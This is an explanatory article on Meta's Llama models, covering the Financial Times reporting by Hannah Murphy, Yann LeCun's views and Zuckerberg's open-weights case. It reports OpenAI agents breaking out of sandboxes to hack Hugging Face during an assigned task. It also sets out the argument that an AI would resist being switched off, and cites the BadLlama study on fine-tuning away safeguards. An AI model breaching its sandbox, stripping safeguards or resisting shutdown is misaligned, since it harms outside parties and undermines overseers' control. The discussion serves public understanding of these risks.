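# Hannah Murphy's Financial Times reporting on Meta's Llama models and open-weights strategy

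## The reporter, and how Llama became public in 2023

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Developers build them into chatbots and other software. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first Llama model in February 2023 and the last in April 2025. For most of that time, anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download the models and run them on their own machines, which nobody could do with the leading models from OpenAI or Google. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, adopted a strategy of giving the models away, later turned to models that Meta kept to itself, and in August 2026 partly returned to the earlier strategy with a release called Muse Glimmer.

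The Financial Times, the London business newspaper, followed this from early on, and Hannah Murphy leads its coverage of Meta. She joined the paper in 2015 as a finance reporter in London. After she moved to San Francisco in 2019, Talking Biz News, which tracks business journalists' careers, announced her as the new Facebook reporter. Her literary agency, Aevitas Creative Management, describes her subject as "Meta, X and the billionaires who run them" in its profile, *Hannah Murphy*.

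On Bluesky, Murphy says she covers X, Meta, TikTok and Telegram, "plus some AI, cyber and misinformation". Her June 2025 cover story for the FT Magazine profiled Zuckerberg and his turn towards Donald Trump's politics. Her award-winning series on the messaging app Telegram examined its finances and its founder. She often co-writes articles. In April 2025, she and her colleague Cristina Criddle wrote about advertisers trying to get their brands into chatbots' answers. The next month, they reported that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, was bringing up South African race relations in reply to unrelated questions.

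A reporter who comes to AI with this background asks who made a decision, what it will cost, who stands to earn from it and whether the people around the boss agree. When Zuckerberg set up a unit to pursue superintelligence in 2025, Murphy wrote that investors "and even insiders, have little insight into its vision and budget". These questions suit a company that spends heavily on a product and then gives it away. They are less useful for finding out how well the product works or how dangerous it might be, so the newspaper's stories need to be read with other evidence on those points.

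### What Meta gave away

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they hold nearly everything it has learned. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does, such as making it answer in the style of a law firm or stop refusing certain requests.

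The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through an app or a paid interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on Muse Glimmer. Controlling access brings in money and lets the developer see what customers do, correct faults and cut people off. A developer that releases open weights gives up all of this for every downloaded copy.

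Open source is an older and stricter idea than open weights. Anyone may use, study, change and share open-source software. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, also requires the code and detailed information about the training data. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Meta still called Llama "open source", which the Initiative disputed.

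How useful a downloaded model is depends on its size. Computers commonly store each weight in two bytes, or sixteen bits, so a model with 65 billion weights, the largest in the first Llama release, needs about 130 GB of memory to hold them. Meta trained it on data-centre processors with 80 GB each, so it would not fit on one. But the weights can be rounded. Limiting each weight to one of sixteen values lets it fit in four bits, or half a byte, which reduces the total to about 33 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The same rounding shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from about 14 GB to 3.5 GB, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

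Actual file sizes differ slightly. In *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, the programmer Simon Willison gave instructions for shrinking the smallest Llama from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. The original file is under 14 GB because the "7B" model has 6.7 billion weights. The smaller file is over 3.5 GB because it contains more than the rounded numbers. Raschka explains in *LLM Memory Calculator* that the scaling factors that turn the rounded values back into usable ones take up room, as do padding and any parts of the model left at higher precision. Running the model takes additional memory.

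### February 2023: release by application, then by torrent

Meta announced the first version, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), a research paper from the same month, explains the reasoning behind them. Earlier researchers had studied how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and had recommended, for example, training a model of 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But a widely used model also costs money each time it runs, and smaller models are cheaper to run. So Meta's researchers trained small models on far more tokens than recommended, and found that the 7-billion-weight model was still improving after 1 trillion. They trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.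 Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 processors.

The reasoning concerned running costs in general, but it produced a model that outsiders with modest machines could use. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most tests. It scored 78.1 against GPT-3's 60.5 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but lost narrowly, 80.1 to 81.0, on a test of everyday physical knowledge. The largest LLaMA was roughly level with the best models that Google and its sister company DeepMind had described, though it was a few points behind on a broad exam of academic subjects, which Touvron and colleagues suspected was because they had trained it on too few books.

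The researchers used only data that was publicly available and, in their judgement, "compatible with open sourcing". Filtered web pages made up 82 per cent of the mixture. Code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5 per cent each, scientific papers 2.5 per cent and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2 per cent. Publicly available material could still be under copyright. Some of the books came from Project Gutenberg, whose texts are out of copyright, and the rest from Books3, a collection already in circulation among people who train models. By July the comedian Sarah Silverman was suing Meta and OpenAI, claiming that they had trained models on copyrighted material from one of her books.

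None of this made LLaMA open to everyone. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered it under a non-commercial licence, for research, to people in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories who applied and whom the company approved case by case. The stated purpose of these conditions was to "prevent misuse". They held for about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a torrent of the model appeared on the forum 4chan, and from there it spread through other online communities. (A torrent is a file-sharing link through which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so that no single site can take it down.)

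Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports the company's statement that some people had tried to get round the approval process and that its approach still allowed it to "balance responsibility and openness". Meanwhile, Meta sent takedown requests, and the code-hosting site GitHub passed one on to a user, whose page then went offline. According to Vice, no major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before.

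People disagreed about how much the leak mattered. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who went looking. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who feared that each new model in free circulation was another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability in it. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark had an interest in the matter. He also guessed that Meta was using open access to set itself apart from its competitors. On the other side, Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, described researchers who wanted generative AI opened up so that people other than the maker and its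 partners could look for flaws.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for technology and the law, put the complaint to Zuckerberg in a formal letter (US Senate, 2023). They wrote that Meta should have known the model would get out, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around it. They accepted that open models help researchers find faults and can keep a few large firms from dominating the field. In their sharpest example, LLaMA wrote a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. The comparison is not quite equal, because ChatGPT was a finished product trained in what to refuse and LLaMA was a raw model meant for study, but the raw model was what people could now download. As evidence of actual abuse in the three months since the leak, the senators cited automated conversations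 on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers had withdrawn, partly over wrong answers. They also asked what Meta planned to change, and in July it became clear that the company planned to release more.

### The Financial Times report of 13 July

On 13 July 2023 the Financial Times reported that Meta was about to release a commercial version of its LLaMA model. The existing licence excluded businesses, but the new version would let them build on the model and adapt it with their own data. According to The Decoder, a German AI news site, the newspaper cited three people familiar with the project. Two articles in American trade publications, SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to release its AI model for commercial use* (2023) and PYMNTS's *Meta Set to Join Google and Microsoft in Commercial AI Race*, also summarised the story. Both credited the newspaper without naming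 Murphy or any other reporter.

The story is still typical of her beat, because its interest lies in Meta's motive. A person with knowledge of the company's high-level strategy said, "The goal is to diminish the current dominance of OpenAI." Another source, whom CoinGeek quoted from the Financial Times, was harsher, saying that Meta had realised it was behind and that opening up its model was a way to catch up while seeming "charitable". The newspaper reported that the model would be free at first and that Meta might look for ways to earn from it later. One source thought Meta could charge companies for fine-tuning the model on their own data.

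PYMNTS got no comment from Meta. In public, the company's executives were making a more high-minded case at the time. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, told a conference in France that open platforms as good as the closed ones might be only weeks away. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's public policy, argued in the Financial Times that a handful of corporations should not control the foundations of the technology, and that companies had benefited from releasing open-source software in the past. Clegg's second point is fairly close to what the anonymous sources described, and Meta could have believed both that openness was good for the world and that it was bad for OpenAI.

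SiliconANGLE observed that the leak had given Meta a head start with developers, because LLaMA had spread so widely in March that they already knew it and had built many variants. They still lacked permission to use it in a business.

### Llama 2, five days later

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, announcing that it was free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). IT-Online (2023) reported that the release included the weights of the basic model and of versions fine-tuned for conversation, and that Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama.

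The newspaper had therefore been right that Meta would soon release a free model for commercial use, but it was less accurate on some details. According to The Decoder's summary, the coming model would generate images as well as language and code, but Llama 2 worked only in text. The summaries also described Meta as trying to catch up with Microsoft, OpenAI's chief backer, but at the release Microsoft was Meta's "preferred partner" and offered Llama 2 to its cloud customers. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that Meta would not charge users directly, but that cloud companies including Microsoft and Amazon would sell access to the model on their own computers. A paid customisation service like the one a source had suggested would have faced competition from the start, since the licence allowed anyone to modify the model and keep ownership of the changes.

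The sources' account of Meta's motive is harder to check, because a product launch looks the same whether the company means to be charitable or to hurt a rival. Andrew Cornwall, an outside analyst at the research firm Forrester, read the motive much as they did. "Meta wants to become the default provider," he told Fortune (2023), adding that a capable free model makes it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. If the model is free, a customer pays only for the computing, which any cloud company can supply, and a company that charges for a closed model of similar quality has to justify the difference. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could afford to let model prices fall.

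The best evidence is Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, which gives a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, change and pass on the model, with one large exception. A company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release has no rights under the licence unless Meta chooses to grant them, "in its sole discretion". Because the test covers only that month, June 2023, a start-up that later grew past the threshold would keep its rights. It is hard to see any purpose for the clause except to keep the largest existing rivals from taking the model without asking. The clause also seems inconsistent with Clegg's case against concentration, although on a kinder reading it applies that case to every large company except Meta.

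Another term bars users from employing Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. That rules out distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, and so protects Meta from competitors of any size. An acceptable-use policy forbids many other uses, including fraud, malware, military work and the running of critical infrastructure. Axios called the licence only partly open source because of conditions like these, and people were still debating them when Zuckerberg published his own defence of open models a year later. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms and require them to delete the model, but it could not disable a copy on someone else's computer, and its takedown requests in March had not stopped the first LLaMA from circulating.

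## Yann LeCun's views in the FT interview of May 2024

Yann LeCun had pressed inside Meta for the commercial release of Llama 2, but he did not believe that any model of its kind would ever think like people do. He said so in an interview that the Financial Times published on 22 May 2024 under the headline "Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence". LeCun had founded Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind Llama and its rivals.

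The interview came at an awkward time for Meta, because its chief AI scientist was telling a financial newspaper that the technology at the centre of the company's spending plans had limited potential. In April, Meta had released Llama 3, and Zuckerberg's promise to spend more on AI had cost the company nearly $200bn in market value. Bangladesh Pratidin (2024) noted in its account of the interview that the spending plans had frightened investors only weeks before.

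LeCun was also criticising the work of colleagues at Meta. About 500 people worked at FAIR, which was pursuing a different kind of AI, while a separate product group called GenAI built Llama 3. Fortune (2024) had reported in January that GenAI also built Llama 2. According to Futu News, LeCun's opinion had caused deep divisions inside Meta, understandably, since he estimated that FAIR's alternative could take ten years.

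### What he thought language models lack

LeCun argued that LLMs have a poor grasp of logic and do not understand the physical world. He also said they have no lasting memory, cannot reason in any meaningful sense and cannot plan hierarchically, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Meta AI Chief*. Planning hierarchically means breaking a large aim into smaller ones until each can be done directly. For example, a person who wants to visit a friend abroad books the flight first and works out how to get to the airport later.

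LeCun's list rested on an argument about data. He thought people never put most of what they know into words, so a system that learns from words will miss it. Two months earlier, he had compared the data available to a model and a child on Lex Fridman's podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said a large model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in over 1,000 trillion bytes, roughly 50 times as much. The Next Web (2024) reported the same ratio in April, along with his description of LLMs as "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence.

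The calculation is crude, since it counts raw signal, much of which repeats from one instant to the next, and children born blind learn to reason well. But it supports the more modest point that a model trained on text misses a great deal of information about the physical world.

LeCun also called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe". He was talking about reliability, rather than weapons or deceit, because a model answers correctly only if its makers have fed it the right training data. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive, LeCun explains why he thinks further training cannot fix this. Developers pay experts to write good answers and then retrain the model on them. That works for common questions, but the possible questions are endless, and eventually a user asks one that nobody prepared for. LeCun says a system that had seemed brilliant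 then "suddenly looks totally stupid".

### Learning from video

FAIR's alternative was world modelling. LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system that has learned how the physical world behaves well enough to predict what will happen in it. One way to train one is to show it many hours of video with parts missing and have it predict the missing parts. LeCun compares this with how infants learn. He says that at about eight months they throw toy after toy from a high chair and watch each one fall, and by ten months they understand that unsupported objects drop.

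An LLM also learns by predicting what it has not seen, but video needs a new design because there are too many possible answers. A language model cannot know exactly which token comes next, but it can give a probability to every token on a fixed list. There is no usable list of video frames. Even a grey thumbnail of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number more than 24,000 digits long. The earlier frames also don't determine exactly how the leaves on a tree will move in the next one. LeCun had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before prediction succeeded so well with text, and he concluded that predicting every pixel was the wrong task.

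LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, E(x), and the hidden part, y, into another list, E(y). A second network, the predictor P, estimates E(y) from E(x). Training adjusts the networks to shrink the distance between P(E(x)) and E(y). Since the system doesn't have to redraw the picture, the encoder can leave out details such as leaves and keep the position and speed of a ball. He compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of each molecule.

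The design has a well-known weakness that researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives the same output for every video, such as a row of zeros, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. LeCun regards preventing collapse as the main difficulty.

A system with a good world model could also plan. The model predicts the state that would follow from the current state and a possible action. Before acting, the system can try many sequences of actions in the model and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun says a plain LLM does not do this because it produces one token after another without any search. For longer plans, he would stack models, with the upper ones ignoring detail so that they can predict further ahead. In 2024 this was mostly a research programme, and he allowed ten years for it, until 2034.

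### Why his doubts favoured open release

LeCun's low opinion of LLMs made it easier to argue for giving them away. According to Fortune (2024), Meta's leaders debated whether to release Llama 2 in the summer of 2023. LeCun said that September that he had "advocated for this internally". In remarks quoted in Fortune's (2024) report on Llama 3, he said he thought open release was inevitable because LLMs would become basic infrastructure that everybody used.

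LeCun's scepticism about LLMs supports his argument for openness more than his point about infrastructure does. If LLMs can never reach human intelligence, nobody acquires a dangerous mind by downloading one, and the risks are those of ordinary software. Human-level AI remains an unsolved scientific problem, and LeCun told Manyika that no one has a monopoly on good ideas for solving it. He accepts that governments or companies might hold back some research for safety or geopolitical reasons, but believes this slows them down.

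This argument has gaps. The point about science is about publishing ideas, which a company can do without releasing finished weights. The point about the ceiling does not address harms that don't require great intelligence, such as fraud, and it depends on LeCun being right about models that did not yet exist. Perrigo, a journalist who was agnostic about existential risk, raised the prospect of systems trained with 10 or 100 times more computing power. If Meta released the weights of such a system and it turned out to be more capable than LeCun expected, the company could not take them back.

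It is also unclear why "intrinsically unsafe" models would be suitable for free distribution. In October 2026, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This is hard to reconcile with his argument that fine-tuning never covers every question. The claim is even weaker for open-weights models, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to give dangerous answers.

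Later events have also weakened LeCun's claim that secretive companies struggle to maintain first-rate research groups. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed, produced the most striking results of 2026. However, both built on a language model design that Google researchers had published openly in 2017, which supports LeCun's case.

### Whether machines would want to take over

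In an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, LeCun had already called the fear that AI might wipe out humanity "preposterous" and said the models of the day were less intelligent than a cat, as Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reported. He expected machines to surpass people in most domains eventually but to remain under human control. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he said in a passage that CoinGeek reproduced, and he offered Albert Einstein, who was neither rich nor powerful, as proof.

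These are two separate claims, and LeCun's case against LLMs supports only the claim that present systems are too stupid to be a threat. Bengio largely agreed with that claim in 2023. According to Digital Trends, he thought the systems of the time were nowhere near posing an existential risk, though he would not rule it out for later ones. When asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton called it "not inconceivable".

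Hinton and others have given a good answer to the Einstein argument. A machine may seek control even if it does not desire power for its own sake, because whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Einstein could pursue physics without an army, but a system that people might interrupt at any moment is in a different position.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents had done exactly what their makers asked, and the fault lay with the "leaky" sandboxes, the enclosures meant to keep them from outside systems. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but agents that break into another company while doing an assigned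 task, with no ambition of their own, are close to what Hinton describes. LeCun's remedy also depends on whoever runs the model building a secure sandbox, which a developer that releases open weights cannot control.

### What the results of 2026 settle

LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot reason has turned out to be wrong, at least for the systems that companies have built around them. De Toffoli and Duede list the main events in mathematics in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further solutions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers and the most famous open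 problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Sceptics have raised fair objections about what this means. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, pointed out that Alpöge guided the work for months and argued that current AI could not have done it alone. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof which gives people no insight is hardly a proof in the sense mathematicians care about. Neither objection is a good defence of LeCun's 2024 statement. A checker rejects any step that does not follow, so a machine that merely sounded logical would have failed, however good its guide. Marcus's point counts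 against the idea that Claude planned the whole project itself, and it fits LeCun's expectation that AI will long remain a staff of research assistants working under human direction.

LeCun has a better defence in what he told Manyika, that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He also said that programs and proofs are special because a computer can check them, which helps to explain why AI systems succeeded at mathematics so early. But using this to defend the interview concedes a good deal, because he had argued there against relying on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and the companies developed these systems by building on LLMs.

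LeCun's position in late 2026 allows for the results and is much narrower than the claim that LLMs cannot reason. At the October event in Seoul, he said that AI outside mathematics and software mostly replays what people already know, according to 박. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) that his reason was that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but most of the real world is much less predictable. Earlier in the year, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he granted that LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding but still saw no path from them to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

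LeCun's case is stronger for the physical world. Household tasks lack the exact rules of mathematics and have no equivalent of Lean, which checks proofs reliably. Robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, LeCun said in Seoul, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). He added that nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Success in mathematics doesn't answer these objections. But what machines cannot do yet is weak evidence of what LLM-based systems will never do, and LeCun's record on reasoning is a reason not to treat current failures as permanent limits.

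It does not show that his own method will succeed, either. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from his own circle in May 2026 showed that current world models remain brittle. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reported that in October an AMI researcher, Quentin Garrido, proposed combining world models with a faster kind of AI that chooses a robot's movements, and cited a study in which robots completed 70 per cent of their tasks. Later that month LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study which, they say, shows a small, well-trained model forming a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, judged that it might be the proof LeCun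 had been looking for. Even Marcus, who welcomed the venture as something genuinely new, allowed in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that LeCun might be building world models the wrong way.

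## Zuckerberg's case for open weights, and the replies on competition and safety

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, explaining why he was giving it away. The largest version had 405 billion weights, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2. Axios' *Meta releases larger version of its open source AI model* (2024) reported that Meta designed it to rival the biggest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Few people could run it at home. At two bytes a weight, it needs about 810 GB of memory, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight of the processors Meta used. Meta therefore also supplied a version that fits on such a server, with many of the weights rounded to one byte.

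Three months earlier, when Meta released the smaller Llama 3 models, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, had told the Financial Times that developers and researchers were welcome to the model but that very large platforms "might just want to piggyback on our investments". Meta was not spending billions, he said, "in order to save Apple money". The newspaper reported that companies such as Apple and Google would have to pay. The licence itself sets no price but, like Llama 2's, requires the largest companies to ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse.

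Clegg also told the newspaper that people had found Llama 2 "a little bit sanctimonious", and that Meta had worked to stop the new models refusing innocent questions. He was describing a product that had to win users, and his tone was less public-spirited than that of Zuckerberg's essay.

### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg based the essay's argument on the history of Linux, the free operating system. Large technology companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, an older system. Linux began as a cheap alternative that programmers could modify. It improved as more of them worked on it, and eventually ran most of the world's servers. He expected AI to develop the same way, and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

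Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so Zuckerberg could say that giving Llama away cost the company no sales. He also said that competition was too close for any one model to give its owner a lasting lead.

Zuckerberg also resented Apple's control over which apps iPhone owners can install. In a passage that the NZ Herald quoted, he complained of "the way they tax developers" and of "arbitrary rules". In 2021 Apple began to make apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta's finance chief estimated that this would cost the company about $10bn in revenue in 2022. Zuckerberg did not want to build the next generation of products on a rival's AI and face similar restrictions again.

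But Meta could have escaped that dependence by building its own model and keeping it private. Zuckerberg argued for releasing the weights because outsiders don't build tools for a model that only one company uses. If thousands of developers use Llama, chip makers tune their hardware to it and programmers find cheaper ways to run it, which benefits Meta's own apps. Meta had done something similar when it published its server designs through the Open Compute Project. Suppliers standardised on them, and Zuckerberg said that this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

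Outside observers saw other motives. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, has no cloud service through which to sell AI, so it needs partners to host Llama. A free model also hurts competitors. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* observed that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, which is bad for a company charging $20 a month for one of them. The damage was limited, though, and by August 2026 Fortune described the American market as increasingly dominated by companies that sell controlled access to closed models.

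Investors wanted to know how Meta would earn back its spending. Analysts expected $120bn of capital spending over three years, according to a Reuters column carried by Lipper Alpha Insight (2024). The column calculated that a 20 per cent return would require $24bn a year in extra profit. At Meta's margin, that would take nearly $75bn in extra revenue, equal to about half the revenue it was likely to earn in 2024. Part of that could come from Meta's own products, since Llama already ran its chatbot, its text tools for advertisers and the assistant in its Ray-Ban glasses, as Fortune described that November. These uses explain why Meta built Llama, but not why it released the weights, because Llama would have helped the advertising business just as much if Meta had kept them private. The case for releasing them rests on the tools and savings that outsiders contribute, and Zuckerberg put no figure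 on those for Llama.

Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that developers could run the 405-billion-weight model on their own machines for roughly half the cost of using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. The comparison was soon out of date, because two weeks later OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-4o that cost half as much for input and a third less for output. Competition from Llama may have been one reason for the lower prices, in which case customers of closed models benefited from it too. Zuckerberg's comparison also assumed that the machines were busy, since a company that owns a server pays for it even when it is idle.

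In July 2024 a Meta executive put total Llama downloads at 300 million, according to the NZ Herald, and in November Fortune put them at over 600 million. These figures are a poor guide to the number of users, because one developer may download several versions, or the same version for several machines. Even so, they show that far more people were working with Llama than the 100,000 who had applied for the first model.

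### The quarrel over "open source"

The Financial Times answered the comparison with Linux in a column of 22 August 2024, *We're a long way from truly open-source AI*. Anyone can build Linux from its published code, but nobody outside Meta could rebuild Llama from its weights. The newspaper reported critics' charge of "open washing", that companies used the good name of open source without accepting its obligations. It also acknowledged the practical benefits. A company can adapt Llama to its own records without handing them to anyone, and the newspaper expected many users to find such a model adequate.

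It wrongly said that the Open Source Initiative owned the trademark to "open source" and could sue companies that misused the phrase. The Initiative gave up trying to register the phrase in 1999 because it was too descriptive to protect. The Initiative could therefore only argue against misuse, and in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* it accused Meta of redefining the term for its own benefit, "at the expense of our freedom".

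The licence fails the Initiative's original rules for software, even leaving aside the question of data. Those rules forbid discrimination against any group of people or field of work, but Llama's terms exclude the largest companies and ban whole kinds of use. In September 2024 Meta went further and denied people and companies based in the European Union the rights to its first Llama models that could interpret images. Meta did loosen some terms. From Llama 3.1 onwards, developers could use the model's outputs to train other models, which the Llama 2 licence had forbidden, provided that the new model's name began with "Llama".

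In October the Initiative published its definition for AI. Fortune (2024) concluded that it clearly did not cover Llama, and neither did a separate definition from the Linux Foundation. Meta replied, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*, that only a few models met the Initiative's definition and none of them was state of the art. That suggests the standard is demanding, but it doesn't justify calling a model open source when it falls short. Other companies avoided the phrase, including the French developer Mistral, which called its Nemo model "open weights". Meta also had a reason unrelated to definitions to keep quiet about its data, since it was defending itself against authors who said it had trained on their books.

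The open-source label had some legal value. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵. That model exceeded the threshold regardless of its label, but the smaller Llama 3.1 models did not.

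Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) raise a deeper objection, about power, in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They argue that people who apply ideas from free software to AI often overlook how few companies can build large systems. Training the three Llama 3.1 models, for example, took 39.3 million processor-hours, or about $79m at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, before salaries and failed attempts. Outside developers can contribute improvements to the next version of Linux, but fine-tuning Llama 3.1 only makes it better for some purpose and cannot turn it into Llama 4. Zuckerberg warned developers that a closed supplier could change its model or stop serving them. Meta could not take back the models they had downloaded, but they still relied on it to pay for and release the next one.

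### Scrutiny, recall and the balance of power

In his argument about safety, Zuckerberg distinguished between unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm, as he described it, ranges from bad health advice to losing control of a very powerful system. He argued that open models should be safer in this respect because more people can examine them and find their faults.

That is true but incomplete. Researchers with the weights can look inside a model and repeat an experiment on the same version years later, which they cannot do with a closed model whose maker keeps changing it. But the safety of open software also depends on repairing the faults people find. When the maintainers of Linux release a repair, most users install it. Meta can publish a corrected model, but the old one still works, and anyone who benefits from the fault will keep it. Scrutiny also takes time, so it works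 better for a flaw that does a little damage every day than for one that appears only once, in a disaster.

Zuckerberg argued that a balance of power would limit deliberate harm, because if everyone has AI, large institutions with more computing power can hold small criminals in check. Meta has experience of this from using software to catch fraud and spam across its apps. The argument works where more computing power improves defence and occasional failures are tolerable. It is much weaker for something like a biological weapon, where the attacker needs to succeed only once and the defenders have to make and distribute a vaccine.

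Zuckerberg thought secrecy would fail to keep models from hostile states. He argued that a model fits on a portable drive, spies are good at their work and most technology companies are poorly guarded, so closed models would leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI while universities and start-ups went without. But security can improve, and releasing the weights guarantees that adversaries get them, which is worse than a risk of theft.

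The critics' strongest point is that outsiders can fine-tune away a model's safeguards, which developers usually add late in training. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported in *BadLlama* that they had done this to a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, without spoiling its other abilities. People also get round the safeguards on closed models, but the company can still catch them and fix the weakness. Careful businesses will use the tools Meta offers developers for testing the safety of what they build, but criminals will leave them out.

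The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* describes how some developers have sought a compromise through tiered access, in which a company gives more of a model to people it has vetted. Meta tried this with the first LLaMA, but the attempt ended when the model leaked.

### Measuring the added risk

All these arguments leave open how much harm a release adds. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the Financial Times that someone looking for help with a bomb or a bioweapon would get no more from these models than from Google, though he accepted that people could use the models to mass-produce misinformation. Zuckerberg makes the same comparison with search engines in his essay. Both men were appealing to marginal risk, which is the harm people do with the released model minus the harm they would have done anyway with closed models, search engines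 and other tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first states who might do what to whom, then establishes how large that danger already is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst next assesses the evidence that an open model makes things worse and asks whether defences can adapt, stating assumptions throughout. For phishing, showing that a model can write a convincing message is not enough, because criminals already write them, and the harder part is often getting them past the filters. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most skipped some steps, so the research did not yet show how large the marginal risk was. Sexual images made without consent were a clearer case, since open image generators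 had visibly made them easier to produce.

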